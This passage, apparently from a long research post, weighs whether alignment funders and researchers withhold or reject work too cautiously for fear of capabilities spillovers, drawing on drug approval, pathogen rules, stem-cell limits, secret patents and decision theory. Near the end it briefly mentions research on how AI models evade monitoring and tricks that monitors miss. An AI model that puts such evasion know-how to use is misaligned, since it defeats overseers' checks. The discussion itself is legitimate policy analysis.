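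A commenter found this hard to believe. He could name five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, gives away millions after a month or two of investigation, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. The manager answered that some organisations wanted money from other donors, some were waiting for staff to review them, and some could make good use of more money but not good enough to meet the foundation's standard. So the shortage of staff explains some of the gaps and the high standard explains others. Nobody in the exchange mentioned spillovers.

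The 2025 call also points to a shortage of expertise. Open Philanthropy said its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. It set a high bar for three topics, including designing networks that are easier to understand. It said this topic had attracted more interest than its progress justified, and that "we may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. It gave these reasons rather than the risk of spillovers, which can be large for new designs, as they were for H3.

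Outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder rejected a proposal for lack of staff or out of fear. In 2024 the foundation's head of AI governance wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why it rejected someone were wrong. Refusal rates by topic would help to tell these explanations apart. A shortage of staff should hold up all sorts of projects, while excessive fear of spillovers should mostly block foundational work on how networks compute. Both can also contribute to the same rejection, because a busy evaluator may drop a proposal with an unclear risk instead of taking a week to estimate it. In that case, hiring more evaluators would reduce over-caution even if no one changed their caution weight.

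### Following up rejected projects

A funder can check some of its rejections by looking at how the projects turned out when they got funding elsewhere, as a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker once did. Coefficient Giving's staff already forecast whether grants will succeed and track the results. They could also forecast whether a rejected project would succeed if someone else funded it, and record whether they rejected it because of cost, competence or spillovers. This would take a few minutes per proposal.

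Earlier interest in evaluating funders focused on the grants they made. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often hits-based grants succeed and offered $1,500 to get it done. Such a study could show that a funder backs too many projects that fail, but not that it misses too many that would have succeeded.

Following up on rejected projects can make a funder look more cautious than it is, because other funders choose the best of those projects. Suppose a fund rejects 100 projects, 10 of which would have gone well. Other funders pick 20 of the 100, including 8 of the good ones. When the fund checks those 20, it finds that 40% went well, although only 10% of all the projects it rejected would have.

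One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers spoke to several donors who had backed projects because they were confident that the fund would have approved them, only more slowly. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project. Because these donors relied on what they assumed the fund would decide, they probably did less choosing of their own, which would make the rejected projects they backed a fairer sample of the fund's rejections. The fund could learn a good deal from how those projects turned out.

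It would learn less about spillovers, which are slow to appear and hard to trace. Funders would also have to confidentially share their reasons for refusing. The grantmaker worried that public explanations would expose private information, put off good applicants and lead other funders to copy the fund's mistakes.

### Lotteries for borderline proposals

Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots between proposals that their reviewers can't rank against each other. The Alignment Project could have done this with its shortlist. Suppose the panel was sure it wanted 40 of the 101 proposals and sure it didn't want 21. The other 40 would then compete for the last 20 grants. Drawing lots would save the panel an argument over these close cases and make it harder to blame a particular reviewer for a bad result.

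A lottery also provides a fair comparison between winners and losers. If 12 of the 20 losers find money elsewhere and do the same work, the funder learns that its grants to the winners changed less than it thought. The other eight never do their work, so the funder can't observe the results directly, but the winners' projects are a good guide to what they would have been.

Twenty cases are too few to reveal much about rare outcomes, as with releasing borderline papers at random. If one in a hundred borderline projects is a great success, 20 lottery winners have an 82% chance of including none. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on rare successes and harms, so a funder would have to hold a lottery every round for years and pool the results to find out.

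The choice of which proposals enter the lottery matters even more. A proposal can be borderline because it will probably achieve little, or because it might do a great deal of good and nearly as much harm. Reviewers will be willing to draw lots for low-impact proposals, but most would want to keep potentially harmful ones out. If they do, the lottery will save staff time but won't test whether reviewers are too cautious about spillovers.

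## What caution has cost in other sciences

When a government restricts one kind of research and leaves a similar kind alone, the unrestricted kind gives a rough idea of how the other would have developed. Researchers have used such comparisons to estimate what the United States lost by limiting research on dangerous pathogens and stem cells, and by restricting patents in wartime. Drug approval offers no such comparison, because every new drug has to go through it. But economists have good figures on how many people each disease kills or disables, so they can calculate how strict the approval standard ought to be.

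### Drug approval

Critics often say that the public blames FDA officials for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a useful one. A patient who died waiting probably never heard of the drug that would have helped. Henry Miller's story about the insulin fits this complaint, and so does Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, in which participants who were held accountable for their decisions put off approving a drug that would have saved more people than it killed. If fear of blame shapes the approval standard, we would expect it to be too strict.

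Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the usual standard for drug trials, which gives a drug with no benefit a 2.5% chance of passing, with the standard that would do patients the least harm. They calculated that the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is deadlier, and too lax for prostate cancer.

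An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), measures harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug does each patient 0.07 of harm, the average from the side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a useful drug does each patient harm equal to the severity of the disease, which is its combined deaths and disability divided by the number of people affected. The model also counts harm during the trial, since a larger trial gives more people a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer. It then finds the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

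| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study. Conventional trials also wrongly reject about one in five drugs that work. The model's trials would reject fewer than one in 50 such drugs for all but one of the diseases.

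We can work out a caution weight from these figures. A fairly demanding conventional trial might have 1,345 patients in each group and a 90% chance of approving a drug that works. In the model, a 2.5% threshold is right for that trial only if approving a useless drug does about three times as much harm as rejecting a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, approving a useless drug does about a tenth as much harm as rejecting a useful one (0.07 against 0.71). An official who applies the usual standard to a pancreatic cancer drug is therefore acting with a caution weight of about 30.

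The prostate cancer result is not quite the opposite error, because the fault in those trials is that they collect too little evidence. The model's threshold can be as strict as 1.2% because the model also makes the trial nearly twice as large, and with more patients both kinds of mistake become rarer. If the trial kept 1,345 patients in each group, the same formula would give a threshold of about 4%, and the usual 2.5% would again be too strict.

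The main weakness of the analysis is its assumption that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If the chance is 60%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a lower chance would reduce it. The model also uses the same side-effect figure for every drug, although some drugs are far more toxic than others.

The results also don't show that fear of blame made the standard strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo call regulators "understandably reluctant" to loosen it, since harmful drugs sometimes get through even under the current standard. But they also trace the conventional figures to quality testing in manufacturing, so officials may have inherited a strict standard that nobody adjusted for deadly diseases.

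### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an American with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law prevented him from owning them. The United States then began to regulate transfers of such pathogens, and went much further after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 require laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", to register with the government, restrict access and have their staff pass security checks.

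In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the pathogen security laws don't cover. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reports their figures, which we can use to calculate how much the cost per paper rose.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
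|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, even though no new rules applied to that research. Dividing by that increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

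Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. According to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't match funding to particular papers. Funding also grew after 2001, and much of a sudden increase may go to buildings and equipment before it leads to more papers. Morse adds that the study didn't account for the type of research or the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He has a stake in the question, since he worked at the agency that enforces the rules for human pathogens and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first ones, but these are reasonable objections.

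The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after the laws, and new scientists entered the field, although many didn't stay. The laws may still have made each paper more expensive, and extra government funding for research may have hidden that loss from anyone who looked only at the number of papers.

The benefit of the laws is even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 88 possible losses of select agents and no thefts, but we can't tell how many thefts there would have been without the laws. In a survey that Morse cites, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, which means that many of the people the laws burdened thought some regulation was worthwhile.

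### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the controversial kind makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes a 2018 proposal by a scientist named Sutton, who had found new mutations in a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages. He wanted to insert them into the virus and test how well it infected ferrets. The results might have helped health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but might also have shown someone how to make one. The interpretability team's problem is much the same.

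The value of such research is disputed even where the papers are public. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread. But it found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines.

It is also unclear how much research the earlier US limits stopped. The government paused funding for some experiments in 2014 and introduced a review panel in 2017. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that critics complain the pause didn't end funding for work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, and that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. If the critics are right, comparing research output before and after those policies would give little indication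 of how much research a strict rule would prevent.

Stricter rules followed in May 2025, when an executive order prohibited federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The government scheduled a more detailed policy to take effect in mid-November 2026. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that several experts expect the policy to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Nobody seems to have measured the research lost to these limits yet, and it would be early to try, because papers from existing projects keep appearing after funding ends.

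How much science loses will depend heavily on how accurately officials identify the dangerous experiments. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of the roughly 20,000 papers that use the term "gain of function" in their title or abstract. Only 15 of them described experiments that met the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. Science would lose very little if a rule stopped just those 15. If officials also stopped 1% of the others by mistake, they would block about 200 harmless papers. A rule based on the term would also miss many dangerous experiments, because most papers describing them don't use it.

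### Stem cells

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with other money. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research the restriction prevented.

They counted the later papers that cited the main stem-cell papers from before the policy. For comparison, they did the same with early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. They also compared authors in the United States with authors elsewhere.

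Suppose American teams cite a set of RNA interference papers and a set of stem-cell papers 100 times a year each before the policy. A few years later, they cite the RNA interference papers 200 times a year and the stem-cell papers 125 times. If stem-cell research would have grown as fast as RNA interference research without the policy, it is 37.5% below the level it would have reached. The study's actual estimate was a shortfall of 35% to 40%.

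Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. Teams with foreign partners also lost less, since their partners worked under looser rules. Scientists who worked at less prestigious American universities and had no foreign partners accounted for more of the lasting shortfall. A funder that rejects alignment research over spillovers may have a similar effect, because well-known researchers can usually find another funder and newcomers often can't.

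The study's main weakness is that it relies on one comparison field, RNA interference. The discoverers of RNA interference won a Nobel Prize in 2006, and if American laboratories took it up unusually fast, the estimate exaggerates the stem-cell loss. Furman and colleagues also admit that citations are a noisy measure of who built on what. And because they compared the United States with other countries, their figure doesn't measure the loss to the world. Some of the missing American research may have happened abroad.

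### Secret patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, and lifted most of them on a single day in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affects later invention.

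The procedure favoured secrecy much as Conjecture's rules do. Reviewers from four agencies looked at each application, and any one of them could have it made secret. To lift the order early, all four agencies had to agree, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. After the war Congress limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it, and gave inventors a right of appeal.

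Because most secrecy orders ended together, a patent application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited 15% more often by later inventors than those filed in 1940. Gross attributes the lower citation rates of long-secret patents to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors couldn't read the secret patents and build on them, so the inventions they would have made weren't available for later inventors to build on.

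Secrecy orders also led the firms that received many of them to move their patenting to other technologies. The shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after most of the orders ended. American stem-cell research recovered within a few years, perhaps because its scientists wanted to stay in the field. A company that has lost money on secret inventions has less reason to return.

Officials chose which applications to make secret, and the inventions that worried them in 1940 may have differed from those that worried them in 1945, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. This makes sense for measuring the effect of lifting the orders, but it excludes the inventions for which secrecy was probably most valuable.

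The study also checks whether secrecy worked, which is unusual for this kind of research. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. This suggests that few people rediscovered the inventions and published them, although an American who tried to patent one might have received a secrecy order too. The finding doesn't show whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions if they had been public.

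### The unpublished graphite measurement

In nuclear physics, withholding one result may have done enormous good. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful, but it works only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at Columbia University and found that it was low enough.

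The physicist Leo Szilard had been trying to organise secrecy for years when, in 1939, he and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships delay publishing their fission papers (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Physicists would still send the papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Several leading American and British physicists agreed. A French team under Frédéric Joliot refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then urged their governments to take up nuclear research.

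A year later Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the carbon figure. Fermi lost his temper but kept the result secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption of graphite in January 1941 and got a much higher figure. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that if Fermi's result had been public, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

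Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that it would have made much difference. A German calculation had put the most neutron absorption a reactor could tolerate at 7.8 millibarns. Fermi's figure for pure carbon was 3.0, which is close to the modern value, although he probably got it through errors that cancelled out. Bothe's was 7.5. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 on theoretical grounds in 1939. A few months after Bothe's experiment, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found that the high reading was probably due to boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the graphite.

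By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron in its graphite but thought it practically impossible to make the graphite purer. Park and colleagues agree. German manufacturers had lost their supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and steelmakers badly needed the coke that remained. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite, but in the winter of 1941–42 physicists learned that a company in Pennsylvania had found an exceptionally pure coke. After correction with modern data, the neutron absorption cross-section was 7.7 millibarns for the German graphite and 4.1 for the best American graphite.

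Their account makes it unlikely that one published number would have given Germany a reactor, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. In 1940 the German army was still interested, and a trustworthy low figure might have started the search for purer graphite a year or two earlier. Even a small chance of helping Hitler build an atomic bomb was a good reason to withhold the number, so Pegram was probably right to ask for secrecy, whether or not it made a difference.

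Secrecy also did harm here by keeping the Columbia result from the French physicists who had escaped to England. They were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the result could have changed their approach, and Szilard's original plan would have sent them the manuscript.

### Measuring the same losses in alignment research

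Most of these studies estimate only the forgone benefit. A good rule or a bad one could cause a 35% fall in stem-cell research, and to judge the rule we would also need to know what harm it prevented. In alignment research, the same method could in principle estimate both the forgone benefit and the prevented harm. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes strategic papers for six months but not others. Someone could follow both groups of papers and sort the later work that cites them into safety and capabilities research. This would show which kind of work the delay held back more, although the two groups would also differ in other ways because DeepMind chose which papers to delay.

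Voluntary withholding is much harder to study than a government rule, which starts on a known date and applies to people who didn't choose it. Researchers drop ideas at different times, and those who drop the most may also be the most pessimistic about AI, which could itself affect their output. MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy has a known start date, but it covered only one institute, and nobody knows how much secrecy contributed to the failure of its main programme.

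The losses may last longer when people withhold research by choice. Many stem-cell scientists disagreed with the funding limits and looked for ways around them, whereas a researcher who abandons an idea for fear of spillovers isn't looking for another funder. But voluntary withholding can be more selective. A researcher can hold back one dangerous finding and publish the rest, while a law on anthrax makes both harmless and risky experiments more expensive.

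Alignment researchers also have less control over what becomes known than the wartime physicists did. Few laboratories could do fission experiments in 1940, and by that summer a committee of physicists was reviewing nearly all American fission papers before publication. Most people who could rediscover an alignment result work on capabilities and have made no promise to keep it secret. Suppose alignment researchers are 1% of the field and each advances capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, in line with Christiano's guesses. If a tenth of them stopped working, alignment would lose 10% of its research and capabilities would lose about 0.01%. A single foundational finding could advance capabilities far more than the average alignment result does.

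The small size of the field would also make a loss difficult to detect. Suppose a branch of interpretability normally produces 20 papers a year, and excessive caution cuts that to 13. If papers appear independently, chance alone would produce a year with 13 or fewer about once in 15 years. Three such years in a row would be hard to explain by chance, but by then AI could have changed enough to alter what the branch studies and how many people work in it.

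## When extra caution is justified

Two facts can justify a caution weight above 1, meaning more caution than a straight comparison of benefit and harm supports. Nobody can take back a published result, and when several people hold the same dangerous result, any one of them can release it. But delay can be irreversible too, and a group in which anyone can block publication will block too much.

### Publishing can't be undone

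A team can publish a withheld finding later, but it can't undo publication. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same problem in land development. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, and people may later learn that it was worth more than they thought. The chance to learn before deciding gives preservation an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

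If the interpretability team immediately publishes its finding about how models pack concepts into neurons, auditors gain 2 in the first year. The later effects depend on whether engineers can use the finding to build stronger models. If they can't (a 60% chance), the later years bring a further gain of 10. If they can (a 40% chance), the later years bring a net loss of 12. The team doesn't know whether they can, but it might find out through a year of private tests.

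| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 + 6 − 4.8 = 3.2 |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, publish only if engineers can't use it | 6 |

If the team must choose between publishing now and never publishing, it should publish, because the expected benefit S is 8 and the expected harm T is 4.8. But waiting for the answer is worth more than either option. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) defines the quasi-option value as the difference in value between waiting with the new information and waiting without it, which is 4.8 here. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the best decision available today, which is 2.8.

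The team counts benefit and harm equally, and declines to publish today because it has found a better option. An onlooker who saw only the refusal would wrongly infer a caution weight above 1.67, the ratio of 8 to 4.8. If the tests always give the right answer, publishing at once is better only when the first year's benefit exceeds T. In this example the first year brings a quarter of the total benefit, so the team behaves as if its caution weight were 4.

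Fisher and Hanemann point out that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If auditors gained 5 in the first year instead of 2, publishing now would be worth 6.2, slightly more than the 6 from waiting. Waiting is also worth 0 if nobody on the team looks at the finding again.

### What the team can learn by waiting

Waiting is better than publishing now only if the team learns something. If the tests show nothing, the team loses a year of benefit and faces the same choice again. Tests that catch only some dangerous findings may not justify the wait either. In the example, even tests that never raise a false alarm must catch more than 42% of dangerous findings to justify it.

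Sometimes the only way to get information is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of California's offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They thought most environmental decisions were different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. When only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger.

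Alignment research has both kinds of uncertainty. The interpretability team can test privately whether its finding makes a small network cheaper to train, but not whether it will give an outsider an idea for a new type of model. The researchers who discovered induction heads would probably not have foreseen H3 even after a year of private tests, because H3's designers were working on a different kind of network. Private tests also could not have shown how much investment ChatGPT would attract.

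A team with several related findings can publish the one that seems least dangerous and watch what engineers do with it. The team learns more this way than by keeping everything private, though the result may take years to appear and is weaker evidence about the findings that worried the team most.

### Delay can't be undone either

The example assumed that the later gain of 10 would survive a year's wait. But suppose auditors need two years to turn the finding into a working tool, and the AI systems they need it for will arrive in two and a half years. If the team waits a year, the tool will come too late. In the example, even with perfect tests, waiting is worse than publishing now if the delay destroys more than about 47% of the later gain.

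Climate policy involves the same problem, according to the OECD. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but it also allows irreversible warming. Because both losses are permanent, the government can't choose on that basis and has to compare how large they are.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that humanity needs time to make each new generation of AI safe. He also estimates the harm from a year's delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much future generations count. He thinks this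 would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

Carlsmith is mainly discussing a slowdown during which alignment research continues. A researcher who withholds alignment research gains a little time but also holds back some of the work that makes the time useful. Suppose a year of alignment research lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and publishing a paper would bring powerful AI forward by a day. Losing that day would raise the risk by about 0.003 points, and the paper would make up for this if it moved alignment research forward by more than a day. If Paul Christiano's guess is right that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety does good, the paper would have to move alignment research forward by more than ten days.

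Carlsmith also gives a reason to be more careful with findings that make AI cheaper to train. Governments might one day limit AI by controlling the supply of chips, but monitoring research on algorithms would be much harder. A method that halves the computing power a model needs would double what someone could do with a hidden data centre. An estimate of T that counts only days of acceleration leaves this harm out. The harm matters more if such limits are likely, and less if other researchers would soon publish the same method.

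### The unilateralist's curse

Ten researchers have each found the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it should be public. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it private is 0.9^10, or 35%. The other 65% of the time, somebody publishes it. With N people and an error rate of p, the chance of release is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When several people can each publish a result on their own, the one most optimistic about its value decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when everyone is unselfish and as likely to underestimate the value of publishing as to overestimate it.

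People can correct for the curse without talking to each other. Before publishing, each should estimate what the result is worth on the assumption that everyone else who has it has decided to keep it private. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the effect for a case where the true value of an action and people's errors in judging it both follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so on any estimate above 0. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. Even someone with a caution weight of 1 should accept this extra caution.

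### When anyone can say no

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block publication. If ten reviewers must all approve a result that would do more good than harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the unilateralist's curse and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

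| Rule for ten people, each wrong 10% of the time | Harmful result released | Beneficial result blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 65% | Almost never |
| All must agree | Almost never | 65% |
| At least six must agree | Under 0.1% | Under 0.2% |

The correction also reverses when any one reviewer can block a paper. With four such reviewers, each should object only if they estimate the paper's value to be below −1, so they should let through some papers that they think do slightly more harm than good. Under Conjecture's rule of unanimous consent, researchers therefore have reason to be less cautious than their own judgement suggests.

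The voting rule does well in the table because the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same forum and misjudge the same papers, each of the three rules fails 10% of the time. Alignment researchers are probably somewhere between these two cases.

Most alignment findings belong to a single team, at least at first. Suppose a team's three co-authors must all agree to publish, and each independently misjudges a paper 10% of the time. They will block a beneficial paper 27% of the time and release a harmful one 0.1% of the time. If ten such teams have independently made the same finding, at least one will almost certainly publish it if it is beneficial, and there is only about a 1% chance that any will publish it if it is harmful. Vetoes inside a team therefore do little damage when many teams have the finding and the most when nobody else is close to it.

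### Conformity and its record

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act or veto alone would do so less often, until the bias disappears. They concede that following this principle might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue against the principle.

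The reply is that societies used to discourage independent action heavily, so the unilateralist's curse may have brought the amount of it closer to the right level. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that modern science has lost most of that restraint because it rewards people for being original and first. They also accept that their principle of conformity would make things worse in a group that already discourages acting alone. An academic whose department counts papers therefore has more reason to apply it than a researcher at an institute where secrecy is the default. Someone who already triples their estimate of the harm, out of a vague sense that others know better, shouldn't also apply the principle, because that would count the same worry twice.

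One of their suggestions is to imagine how the others would vote and follow the majority. That works only if people know roughly what the others think. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seem to have overestimated how worried their colleagues were about capabilities. A researcher who made the same mistake would imagine a vote against papers that most colleagues would have approved.

### Closing a field before it becomes dangerous

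In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supports closing interpretability research once it could advance capabilities, because he expects that if the field succeeds well enough to matter, it will produce serious capabilities gains before it makes AI safe. Until then he supports open research, partly because secrecy would make it harder for the field to grow. He thinks it is much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

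This position avoids most of the harm of secrecy while the field is young, but it depends on someone recognising when to go private. By the time a finding is obviously useful to engineers, earlier papers may have brought them close enough to find it themselves. Researchers who go private much earlier lose the criticism and recruits that Soares wants to keep. Soares didn't offer a way to tell when the moment has come, and said he had no good solution to the conflict.

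A commenter on his post suggested going private when a project "feels like you're really getting somewhere", then working only with people who have signed an agreement or promised to keep it secret. Researchers would accept slower progress as a result. But a project can feel successful without being dangerous, and most researchers feel at some point that they are getting somewhere.

### Publishing nothing

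Another LessWrong post goes much further, asking people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, including most alignment research. Its author argues that alignment researchers have to finish before capabilities researchers do, so a paper is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than capabilities. The author thinks this is almost never true, because far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and those building it can use most methods for understanding or controlling AI. The author also thinks alignment needs more steps that must be done in order, so it suffers more when time runs short.

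The author rejects the excuse that any one paper makes little difference, because a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. That is correct, but researchers have to estimate the direction for each paper. The author applies the ordinary decision rule, S > T, with a caution weight of 1, and calls for publishing nothing because they believe T is larger than S for nearly all alignment research.

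Several commenters thought the author had overestimated T. They argued that it is hard to think of anything that helps engineers much, and that the valuable part is knowing which ideas work. Engineers already have too many ideas to try, so they ignore most that come without experiments. This argument is a good reason not to worry about a speculative blog post, but it doesn't apply to a finding with strong experimental support. One commenter also asked for examples of alignment research that had advanced capabilities, and suggested that a trusted third party could check any that were too dangerous to name.

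If there is no private network for sharing ideas, the author advises people to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI and do something else. A commenter objected that people can't do their best thinking in such secrecy. Carlsmith also disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to give up on technical research, and expects serious work on AI safety to be worthwhile even if alignment turns out to be hard.

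### A small field and a large one

Another reply used the small size of the alignment field as an argument for publishing. More than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was as good at it as the people already there, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. If not publishing would halve progress on safety, publishing seems clearly better, even if safety research advanced capabilities as much as work aimed at advancing them.

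The argument works well when progress comes from adding one finding to another. If alignment researchers make 100 useful findings a year and capabilities researchers make 1,000, one more finding equally useful to both adds 1% to alignment progress and 0.1% to capabilities progress.

The small size of the alignment field is a much weaker reason to publish a finding that makes everyone faster. If a new method saves all researchers 1% of their time, alignment and capabilities research both speed up by about 1%, regardless of their size. General tools and cheaper training methods have this effect. A researcher can therefore rely on the field's small size to justify publishing an ordinary result, such as how a model represents dates, but not a better way to train models.

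### Ideas that others will find anyway

Steven Byrnes withholds ideas that people will have to discover on the way to AGI, and waits for someone else to publish them. The best argument for this policy is that he may keep working on an idea in private. If others take a year to publish it, he can spend that year on safety work that depends on it, then release the work when the idea is public. This gives alignment research a small head start without giving engineers one. But if twenty other alignment researchers would have worked on the idea too, the field gets one researcher-year of work instead of 21. The policy therefore works best for ideas that few other people would have worked on.

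His policy also has a natural end, because he plans to speak openly once the idea is public. But if he is wrong that others are bound to find it, it may stay private for good, and he would have to reconsider whether to publish it. He could set a date for that decision.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 two AI companies withheld results that plainly could do harm. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public, and urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that are based on different mathematics.

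*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The companies cited her in their statement. Their position is compatible with hers, because a company can keep looking for weaknesses while withholding the details of those it finds.

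Withholding the method does little harm here because defenders don't need it. A bank that hears the warning can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. Alignment researchers usually can't separate a warning from the details behind it, since auditors need the interpretability team's finding to build a tool. Research on how models evade monitoring is the closest match, because a company that finds a trick its monitors miss can tell other companies which type of monitor to replace without explaining the trick.

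Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. Anthropic seems to have decided what to publish based on the likely harm of each result, as Byrnes recommends, rather than by a rule for the whole subject.

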